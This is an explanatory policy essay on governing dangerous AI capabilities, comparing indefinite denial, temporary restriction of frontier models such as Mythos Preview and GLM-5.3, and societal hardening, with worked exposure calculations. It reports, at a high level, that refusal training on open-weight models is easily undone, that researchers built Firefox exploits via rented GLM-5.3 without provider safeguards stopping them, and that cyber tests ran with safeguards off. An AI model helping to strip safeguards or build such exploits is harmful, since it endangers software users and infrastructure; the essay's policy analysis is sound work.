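# Restricting the most capable AI while preparing society for capabilities that have spread

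## What the strategy proposes and the terms it uses

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could build complete attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it is also strong at building such attacks.

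Under some proposals for managing dangerous AI capabilities, developers and governments restrict access to the few most capable systems while society prepares for what almost anyone, including criminals, can already do with AI or will soon be able to do. Most of the disagreement is about how much to restrict access, for how long, and how much to rely on preparation.

### Weights, access and safeguards

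An AI model consists of weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute (a compute threshold), and others to models that score above a set level on tests of a dangerous skill (a capability threshold). A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing if competitors release better ones.

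Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, withdraw the model, or tighten its safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up those controls. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

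In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward. They also note that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers have not published the training data or the training process.

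Not everyone can run and retrain the largest open-weight models, because doing so takes a lot of hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But an attacker can also pay an online provider to run a model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 this way in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, their work for the research group Epoch AI. Once they had a working setup, about $1,000 of computing was enough to attack each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Research and preparation had cost them over $100,000. Still, the hardware barrier looks much lower for someone who only wants to use a model than for someone who wants to alter it.

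A closed model is not necessarily restricted, since developers sell many closed models to the general public, with safeguards. The restricted tier is the set of models or capabilities to which someone deliberately limits access, and the tier boundary separates these from the ones left to spread. Trusted access means giving vetted users a model, or a less guarded version of it, that the public cannot have. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through its programme Project Glasswing. Z.ai did something similar on a small scale. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and it let selected security partners use the model in the meantime.

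### What each part is for

Restriction is meant to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The developer of a new model cannot stop others from eventually reaching the same level, but it can keep its own model from being the one that makes a dangerous capability available to everyone. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Hardening aims to reduce the harm from these capabilities once they are generally available.

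*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls the two parts capability-modifying interventions and adaptation. Capability-modifying interventions change which capabilities exist and who can access them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and adjusts society so that they do less damage. The argument for using both is that relying on control of developers becomes less feasible as advanced AI gets cheaper to develop.

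The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the same researchers, adds that users find ways around safeguards and that thieves may steal the weights of a closed model. It also points to dual use, meaning that the same skill can serve good and bad ends. For example, Anthropic reported that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at fixing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them, so restricting the model takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic cites the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that feeds software many odd inputs to expose flaws. Fuzzers helped attackers when they first came into wide use, but they are now a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves.

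Hardening means making specific changes so that an attack fails or does less harm. For instance, the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied partly on an undisclosed flaw. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla, the browser's maker, which fixed it in the October 27 release. Resilience is a broader term, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

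The essay on adaptation works through an example: an AI system that sends convincing scam emails automatically.

- Avoidance means less misuse in the first place. Governments can pass laws against such scams and visibly enforce them.
- Defence assumes that the emails go out anyway. Better spam filters and a warier public keep the scammer from getting anyone's password.
- Remedy assumes that the scammer got it. Insurance or a compensation scheme returns some of the money.

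The spam filter is an example of hardening. Compensation does not stop attacks, but it makes a society more resilient.

The same essay uses cars as an example of successful adaptation. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and drink-driving laws. The comparison is encouraging but generous, because cars spread over most of a century and the essay acknowledges that AI's pace and ubiquity make adaptation harder.

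Most versions of the strategy combine restriction with preparation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that preparation must reinforce, not replace, efforts to govern AI at the source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, partly because preventing the misuse of open-weight models is so difficult. The two parts also affect each other. Restriction only postpones harm if nobody fixes anything during the delay. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of an open-weight release depends on what the model can do, the setting in which people use it, the likely attackers, and societal resilience. If they are right, a better-defended society can restrict less without taking on more risk.

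### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two targets for restriction. A frontier target is whichever models are currently the most capable. A fixed-capability target is any model that reaches a set level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid.

Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level that someone has already reached keeps getting cheaper because chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

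Suppose a government restricts the world's five most capable models to keep novices from attacking the power grid. This works at first because only those five can help a novice. A year later, five better models have replaced them at the top, so the rule no longer covers the original five. It also doesn't cover the cheaper models that now match them. All of these uncovered models can still help a novice attack the grid.

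AISI's tests suggest that months may be enough for this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had beaten a much harder simulation in every completed run. That simulation has stronger security controls and no way in planted by AISI. A rule whose threshold closely follows the frontier could by now exclude a model with Mythos Preview's April abilities, even though those abilities are as dangerous to a company with a weak network as they were in April.

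A fixed threshold fails just as badly when the aim is to follow the frontier. Suppose a government wants to know who is building the most advanced systems, perhaps to verify an agreement between the United States and China, so it registers every model that passes a certain test. In the first year, only two or three companies have models that pass. Some years later, hundreds of models pass, most of them unremarkable, and the register is of little use for identifying who is ahead.

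For misuse, then, a fixed level of skill is the right target, but it is hard to enforce. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. In her view, AI develops this way, although nuclear technology did not. Similarly, she says export controls on chips are useless against a person with eight graphics chips in a basement but much more realistic against a cluster of several hundred thousand.

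Toner also considers the objection that the frontier may be what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can beat attackers with weaker ones. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but the Firefox experiment shows one limit. GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders had already found and repaired those flaws, but even a better model can't protect users until the repairs reach their machines.

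### From forecast to wide availability

A dangerous capability passes through three stages: people foresee it, then only frontier models have it, then it is widely available. Building exploits is a convenient example. An exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw, and Epoch AI warns against confusing the skill of building one with the skill of finding the flaw. Building was the bigger worry at Anthropic, where Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and join these into a complete chain.

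There was less warning of AI's cyber capabilities than the order of the stages suggests. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to build exploits; the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Z.ai did have GLM-5.3 practise security tasks, but the company still wrote on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Foresight has been better in biology, where leading companies test how much their models help people to make weapons. OpenAI stated in its safety documentation for Deep Research, a research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear forecast and as the moment to start work on defences.

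For exploit-building, the frontier-only stage ran from April to late August 2026, a little under five months. That is within the four to seven months AISI measured for slightly older open-weight models. The defenders in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

Wide availability began when Z.ai published the model's weights. After that, no one could withdraw the model, and the remaining options were to harden software and limit the damage. A capability can also reach this stage with little new hardware or data. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, an open-weight release from June, but its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. A forecast based only on what open models could do in June would have missed how close they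 were to doing more.

Defenders can work during both earlier stages, the warning and the lag. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. For any one capability, the strategy succeeds if hardening takes less time than the two stages combined. It can fail because the lag is short, because nobody saw the capability coming, or because hardening is slow.

There are three competing views on what to do about this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to deny catastrophic capabilities to malicious actors indefinitely. Toner would delay their spread for a limited time and use that time to prepare. Others would put resilience first and restrict little. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) leans that way and doubts that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been a disaster, though he admits to being nervous about it. Proponents of the three views disagree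 about where to draw the line, how fast capabilities cross it, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether society can finish hardening its defenses in time.

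## The case for denying dangerous capabilities indefinitely

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for keeping the most destructive AI capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The plan is modelled on nuclear nonproliferation, in which rival powers worked together to keep fissile material away from terrorists.

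The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues has no end date, and it bans publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. But they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Their argument, more than their own summary of it, supports the stronger position that some capabilities should stay restricted for as long as possible.

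### The argument from a single attack

The argument has four premises:

1. AI lowers the skill that mass harm requires.
2. Some people will try to cause such harm.
3. One success could be catastrophic.
4. In some fields, defence is much slower or more expensive than attack.

If all four hold in a field, it is dangerous to let the capability spread and rely on defenders to catch up.

An example with invented numbers shows why a short delay may not be enough. Suppose ten groups a year try to use an unrestricted capability, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, in a year, and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in a decade. If restrictions leave only one group a year with access, the risk over the decade falls to about 10%, so even imperfect restrictions help a lot. But if they lapse after ten years and nothing else has changed,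 the risk over the next decade is 63% again. This is a reason to keep the restrictions where defences can't improve much in the meantime.

As evidence that AI can supply dangerous skills, Hendrycks and colleagues cite tests in which some models without biological safeguards beat experts at virology questions. These tests don't measure laboratory skill, and the paper's appendix proposes a more direct trial of whether amateurs in a controlled setting can create powerful biological or cyber weapons. The evidence in cybersecurity has grown since they wrote. They thought only states and highly skilled operatives could carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. A year later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Still, Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox needed costly preparation, so AI may so far have helped competent attackers more than novices.

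Hendrycks and colleagues' example of people who will try to cause mass harm is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, but the attack killed 13 people and injured over 5,000, and they think a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. The case is three decades old, which suggests that such groups are rare, but the argument holds even if there are only a few. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

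The premise about catastrophe is strongest for biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a global disaster. An attack on a power grid does not spread this way, but it could destroy transformers that take years to replace.

Biology and infrastructure are also the two fields in which Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage. Developing a cure takes a long time, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure suffers from patch lag, the delay between the release of a software fix and its installation, which can last years or decades. Some systems can't stop running for an update. Others depend on old software for compatibility, or on software whose maker has gone out of business. Operators have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

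Software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser, is an exception in their account. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks used the gap before fixes reached users, which suggests the exception is slightly too generous. But that gap is much easier to shorten than one of several years.

Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a rule for any dual-use technology. If the technology favours defence, it should spread widely. If it favours attack and the harm can scale up to a catastrophe, states should limit its spread. If it favours attack but the harm stays local, they call it debatable whether to limit its spread. This rule is narrower than a call to restrict all powerful AI.

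The rule is hard to apply because it classifies individual capabilities, while developers release whole models. A model that finds flaws in a browser may also find them in a water plant's old control software. The developer of a closed model can try to separate the two uses with filters and checks on customers. The developer of an open-weight model has to release both skills or neither, so a single catastrophic skill that favours attackers is reason enough to withhold the weights, however useful the rest of the model is.

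### The three means of denial

An attacker can build or run a model on their own chips, get weights that someone else produced, or use a model through its developer's service. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a barrier against each route, which they call compute security, information security and AI security, respectively.

Compute security is meant to keep advanced chips from rogue actors. Governments would treat these chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit datacentres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. They would also confirm that supposedly obsolete chips are taken out of use rather than resold.

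Changes to firmware, the software closest to a chip's hardware, could also make smuggled chips harder to use. A chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, which is usually enough to identify the country it is in. It could then shut down after crossing a forbidden border. Other designs would make a chip stop working without regular cryptographic approval, or let it connect only to chips on an approved list, so that a smuggler could not easily assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not eliminate them.

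They start with chips partly because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, unlike data or algorithms. They also report a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that a group with few chips can't build the best model of the day, but weaker evidence that it can't have a dangerous one, because the compute needed for any fixed level of skill keeps falling. Chip records also don't stop someone from renting time on chips that a legitimate company owns, as Epoch AI did. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

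Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them from theft and leaks. Much of the advice is mundane, such as using multi-factor authentication, setting screens to lock automatically, and limiting access to the weights to staff who need it. The danger also comes from inside companies. An employee might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it, or a foreign government might pressure a researcher visiting their home country.

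Hendrycks and colleagues aim to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, but not from the most capable states. Stopping those states could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could then get the weights, and terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons. They therefore want an international agreement against publishing expert-level virologist models.

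AI security covers models that the public can use through a service. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, scan both requests and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Know-your-customer checks would let a verified virologist get help that an anonymous account could not, and make it harder for a banned user to return. Governments would test these safeguards themselves, since much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing as a way to keep developers improving these safeguards, because best practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

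Some safeguards have reportedly withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. Such safeguards help only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Hall points out this limit in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, as Chinese open-weight models become more popular.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some failures in every layer of defense and rely on the other layers to catch most of what gets through. This works against a thief or a would-be customer, who may have to get past several barriers. A developer that publishes its weights removes most of those barriers at once. The plan calls for restrictions on open-weight models with advanced cyberattack capabilities, and GLM-5.3 is plausibly one. After Z.ai released it, better security at Anthropic could no longer deny attackers the skills that GLM-5.3 had. Indefinite denial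 therefore requires every developer near the frontier, including those in other countries, to restrict the capability for as long as it remains dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues give much less detail about what society should do with the time. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure and stockpiling personal protective equipment, and think politicians may be more willing to pay for this once AI is prominent and the economy is growing faster. They set no schedule and don't say how well protected a society would have to be before it could relax the restrictions.

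### Terrorists and rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rivalry between states as a separate problem. Their answer to it is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, at first by hacking the training process and in the extreme by striking datacentres. States that expect sabotage should be discouraged from trying.

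The plan treats superpowers and terrorists differently because threats can change what a superpower intends to do, but terrorists are less predictable, so it tries to limit what they are able to do. It accepts that several "responsible states" will have AI they could turn into weapons, and it rejects both an American monopoly and release to everyone. Someone could find the sabotage doctrine reckless and still agree that terrorists should not be able to run AI with an expert virologist's skills on their laptops.

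The aim of stopping terrorists is harder to separate from the aim of limiting a rival state when the controls apply to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate smuggling with a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China, rather than to a terrorist group or a small pariah state. The inspectors and location checks that keep chips from terrorists would also enforce American limits on China. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will copy the United States if it sees Washington guard chips like fissile material, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to wonder which aim the controls serve.

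### What the United States and China could do together

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on self-interest to produce cooperation. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that attackers can't simply pick the least restrictive one in either country. The two governments could also share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts and likely aims. Hotlines between them could stop a terrorist attack from turning into a war if a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible, though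 they would not deny anyone a capability.

Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they are enough, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes weapons easier to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared datacentres. Both can be right, because a datacentre for training frontier models is much harder to hide than a few servers in an ordinary building.

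The two Chinese participants who respond to Chan share the goal but want narrower measures. Qi Haotian recommends small, separate steps, such as parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, and opposes broad limits on the spread of capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argues that the nuclear system depended on control of scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, commercial and already widespread. Zheng would avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes", concentrate on the most catastrophic uses, and involve other countries and the United Nations. A ban on publishing expert virologist models might fit Zheng's approach, but a worldwide register of advanced chips probably would not.

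The US and Chinese governments have taken up part of this agenda. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to ensure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks. The leaders met again in September, and according to the Chinese account, the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) found it unclear what would count as a serious incident.

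By November the plan was for the dialogue to share testing methods as well, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to Chan's hotline and a first step toward his common guidelines. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns conflict between states and does nothing to keep a model from terrorists.

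Neither shared testing methods nor an alert channel would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should not use its talks with Beijing to press for limits on publishing models. Almost all of China's models are open, and Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States has no such restrictions itself, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip export controls out of the talks and begin with technical exchanges, including work on making open models harder to misuse.

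Their advice may well be the best way to keep the talks going, but it leaves out the two measures that indefinite denial most depends on. They accept that release restrictions could be added to the agenda later, once the two sides have built some trust. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about six weeks after they wrote this.

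## The case for a temporary restriction used to prepare

In her 2025 essay, Toner accepts most of the argument for denial. She agrees that some people will try to cause mass harm with AI and that one success could be catastrophic, but disagrees that the only answer is to keep the models from nearly everyone. She expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and wants governments to use the time before then to prepare.

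### Why denial gets harder

Her case rests on the falling cost of matching a level of skill that someone has already reached. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used at least $4.6 million of computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

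Suppose a government had decided in 2020 to keep GPT-3's abilities away from criminals. It would have had to watch one company at first, dozens four years later, and eventually many small firms and hobbyists, nearly all with innocent aims. Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the authorities would have to limit people's access to chips or monitor what they do with AI, and that a determined attacker would still get around the controls. Each year such a regime has to intrude on more people and stops fewer attackers, which is why she calls lasting denial both authoritarian and ineffective.

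GPT-3 is imperfect evidence, because no government tried to stop others from matching it. Controls on chips and on publishing model weights would presumably have slowed them down. Toner's argument is also much stronger for the fifth year of a restriction than for the first, when only a few companies need watching.

Toner argues that if a dangerous capability is going to become widely available, society needs some protection from it other than a ban. Many supporters of open-source AI stop at the conclusion that nobody should attempt a ban, since it would be draconian and wouldn't work, but she replies that this leaves the original problem unsolved.

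### What to do with the time

Toner's adaptation buffer begins only when people can forecast a specific capability. A general worry about AI and bioweapons is too vague to plan around, so she separates models that help a novice make a known pathogen from models that help experts design something more sophisticated, work that often involves specialised biological tools.

One of the two ways she suggests to lengthen a buffer is to delay its end with limited, targeted restrictions. She thinks it is valuable that frontier developers keep new models private and that open equivalents follow only months or years later, and she is happy to call this nonproliferation if others want to. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which Fasano and colleagues describe as a head start for defenders, is a restriction of this kind.

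The other way to gain time is to start preparing earlier, using better forecasts. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building the means to test models too early. Earlier forecasts also take nothing away from legitimate users, but they only help if somebody acts on them.

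For cybersecurity, Toner proposes that governments teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face and help them change their practices. Governments would also encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best available models, so that ordinary security software gains new capabilities before attackers do. They would also plan for recovery from an attack that disrupts the whole economy.

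Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding outbreak detection systems. She would also fund vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and build the capacity to produce treatments quickly. She says that she isn't an expert in either field and that these are only sketches of the right kind of measure.

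Most of this preparation doesn't need a frontier model. In an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner points out that preventing bioterrorism also depends on whom the FBI is tracking and how early it detects plots. She thinks people spend too long asking what the most advanced model could do for defence, and that it matters more whether the staff of a water treatment plant, who may know little about AI, can get a finished tool that works.

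This is also why Toner finds it naive to assume that all will be well because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Even if that is true in the long run, a teenager can start using a new model almost at once, while the thousands of organisations that run American infrastructure have to deal with very old code and complicated divisions between their office computers and the systems that control machinery. She therefore expects a "dangerous transition period". The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues fit this expectation, since users were still vulnerable after Mozilla had written the fixes.

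### Choosing what to prepare

Toner's lists don't say how to choose among the measures. Bernardi and colleagues offer a method. They trace how an AI system comes to do damage in five steps:

1. Someone develops the capability.
2. The capability diffuses, meaning that various users get access to it.
3. Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm.
4. The use succeeds and causes an initial harm.
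5. The initial harm leads to wider impact, such as deaths or economic losses.

Restrictions act on the first two steps, while avoidance, defence and remedy act on use, initial harm and impact, respectively.

One of Bernardi and colleagues' worked examples is cyberterrorism, in which a small terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. They suggest that such a group may be more willing to attack than a state because it has less fear of retaliation. The initial harm is that a vital service goes offline or suffers lasting damage. The impact could include great loss of life, or even a war. Attacks like this are possible without AI, since state hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities and damaged nuclear infrastructure in Iran.

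For avoidance, governments could agree to detect, track and prosecute cyberterrorists together. They could also get better at spotting intruders who have entered an infrastructure network but haven't yet acted. For defence, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and share information about attacks so that one utility learns from an intrusion at another. For remedy, hospitals could install backup power, cities could rehearse restarting the grid, and compensation schemes could spread the costs.

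These measures need different amounts of foresight. Someone has to know about a flaw to patch it, but a hospital's backup generator works whatever flaw the attackers used, and whether or not they used AI. Remedies are therefore especially useful when forecasts are poor. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend strengthening infrastructure and institutions because they expect existing safeguards to fail to prevent some incidents. But a generator doesn't stop the attack, and some harms may have no adequate remedy.

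Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle for finding the best measures, and don't claim that the ones in their example are the best. Society identifies and assesses the risks, then identifies and assesses possible responses, then carries out the chosen responses and measures whether they work.

For the attack on infrastructure, the cycle could begin before anyone trains the model. Reports of planned large training runs would show where new capabilities are likely to appear, and tests of unreleased models would show which ones have appeared. DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, have already invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. Researchers would then compare responses by cost, effectiveness and how much they hinder useful activity. After a trial at some utilities, a government could extend a measure, change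 it or drop it.

Carrying out the responses may be the slowest step. People took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time. They also want governments to encourage companies to give defenders access to AI, because frontier models could find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. So, like Toner, they see restriction as a way to make time for adaptation.

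### How long society is exposed

A simple calculation shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration, not a published model. Suppose people foresee a capability N months before it appears in a frontier model, and begin hardening at once. Hardening takes H months. An open-weight model would normally match the frontier model after a lag of L months, and restrictions add D months to that. Society is then exposed for

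H − (N + L + D) months,

or not at all if the result is zero or negative.

Suppose the frontier model arrives in month 2 (N = 2). Without restrictions, attackers would have an equivalent five months later, in month 7 (L = 5). Restrictions delay that by one month, to month 8 (D = 1). Hardening finishes in month 12 (H = 12), so even with restrictions society is exposed for four months. The table changes one term at a time.

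| Term | What could change it | New value | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, time to harden | More staff and ready-made tools for operators | 8 | 0 months |
| N, warning | Better tests and forecasts | 5 | 1 month |
| L, lag | Open-weight developers catch up faster | 2 | 7 months |
| D, added delay | Developers hold back open weights for longer | 3 | 2 months |

A month gained on any term reduces the exposure by a month, but some terms are much easier to change than others. A government can speed up its own hardening without anyone else's agreement, but to increase D it needs every developer about to publish an equivalent model to hold back. Theft can reduce both L and D to zero. If an attacker steals the frontier model on its first day, the exposure is ten months. Giving access to selected users also has risks, since Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to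 researchers on request.

L has been measured in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. With the other numbers unchanged, that would mean two or three months of exposure. But any measured lag already includes any delays developers chose, so it may include part of D, and adding a full month for D could count some of the same delay twice.

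H is much harder to estimate, since different parts of society finish preparing at different times. A browser maker might need weeks. If a power company needs five years to replace its old control software, the exposure is 60 − 8, or 52 months, and a few extra months of restriction hardly matter.

The harm from a month of exposure also depends on which capability has spread. Lambert thinks an open-weight Mythos would have looked like an acceleration of existing cyber risk, not a sudden change in kind. If he is right, four months of exposure to better hacking tools might cause many expensive incidents but no catastrophe. The same period of exposure to an engineered pathogen could be far worse.

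The calculation also treats every duration as known in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a case in which selected defenders get a model first, the public gets it later, and nobody knows exactly how long anything will take. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying their protections and λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers get an equivalent model from somewhere else. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. If the public release comes after τ years, the chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers and the release is

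μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to prepare, attackers take three months to get the capability by other means, and the public release comes after a year. The defenders finish first only about 11% of the time. Postponing the release forever would barely help, because their chance would still be only 1/9. A long restriction can therefore be nearly useless in such cases.

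The formula also shows that defenders can finish first even when they are slower on average. Suppose defenders need 12 months on average and attackers need eight, with no public release. The difference between the averages suggests four months of exposure. Under Commey's assumptions, defenders would still finish first 40% of the time, but they would sometimes finish years too late.

Commey mainly argues that a restriction may delay the wrong people. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A small organisation that needs to defend itself often can't do any of these. If its work depends on the restricted model, a larger D makes H larger too. Restrictions do delay opportunistic attackers a lot, because unlike well-resourced attackers they have few other routes.

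Commey compares permanent control, a temporary head start for defenders, and two kinds of immediate open release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. With the other inputs at their illustrative starting values, the head start is best when opportunistic misuse is fairly high, and permanent control is best when misuse is severe and it takes sophisticated attackers a long time to find a substitute. Toner's dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues is close to this, since she stresses how quickly substitutes arrive and they stress how much damage one attacker could do.

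Restriction can also compete with hardening for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert both from upgrades to cyber infrastructure. If a policy delays the spread of capabilities by one month but delays hardening by two, society is exposed for a month longer.

### When the buffer shrinks or disappears

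Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. She is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and possibly a loss of control over AI.

The illustration shows why several threats at once would be so difficult. Suppose experts foresee two dangerous capabilities on the same day, each takes 12 months to harden against, and the same engineers must handle both. If they work on one at a time, they finish the first in month 12 and the second in month 24. The exposure to the second is 16 months, even though nobody was slow to notice it. Cyber and biological threats mostly need different specialists, so they would overlap less than two cyber threats would, but they would still draw on the same budgets and ministers' time. This is another reason to favour measures that help against many attacks,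 such as recovery drills.

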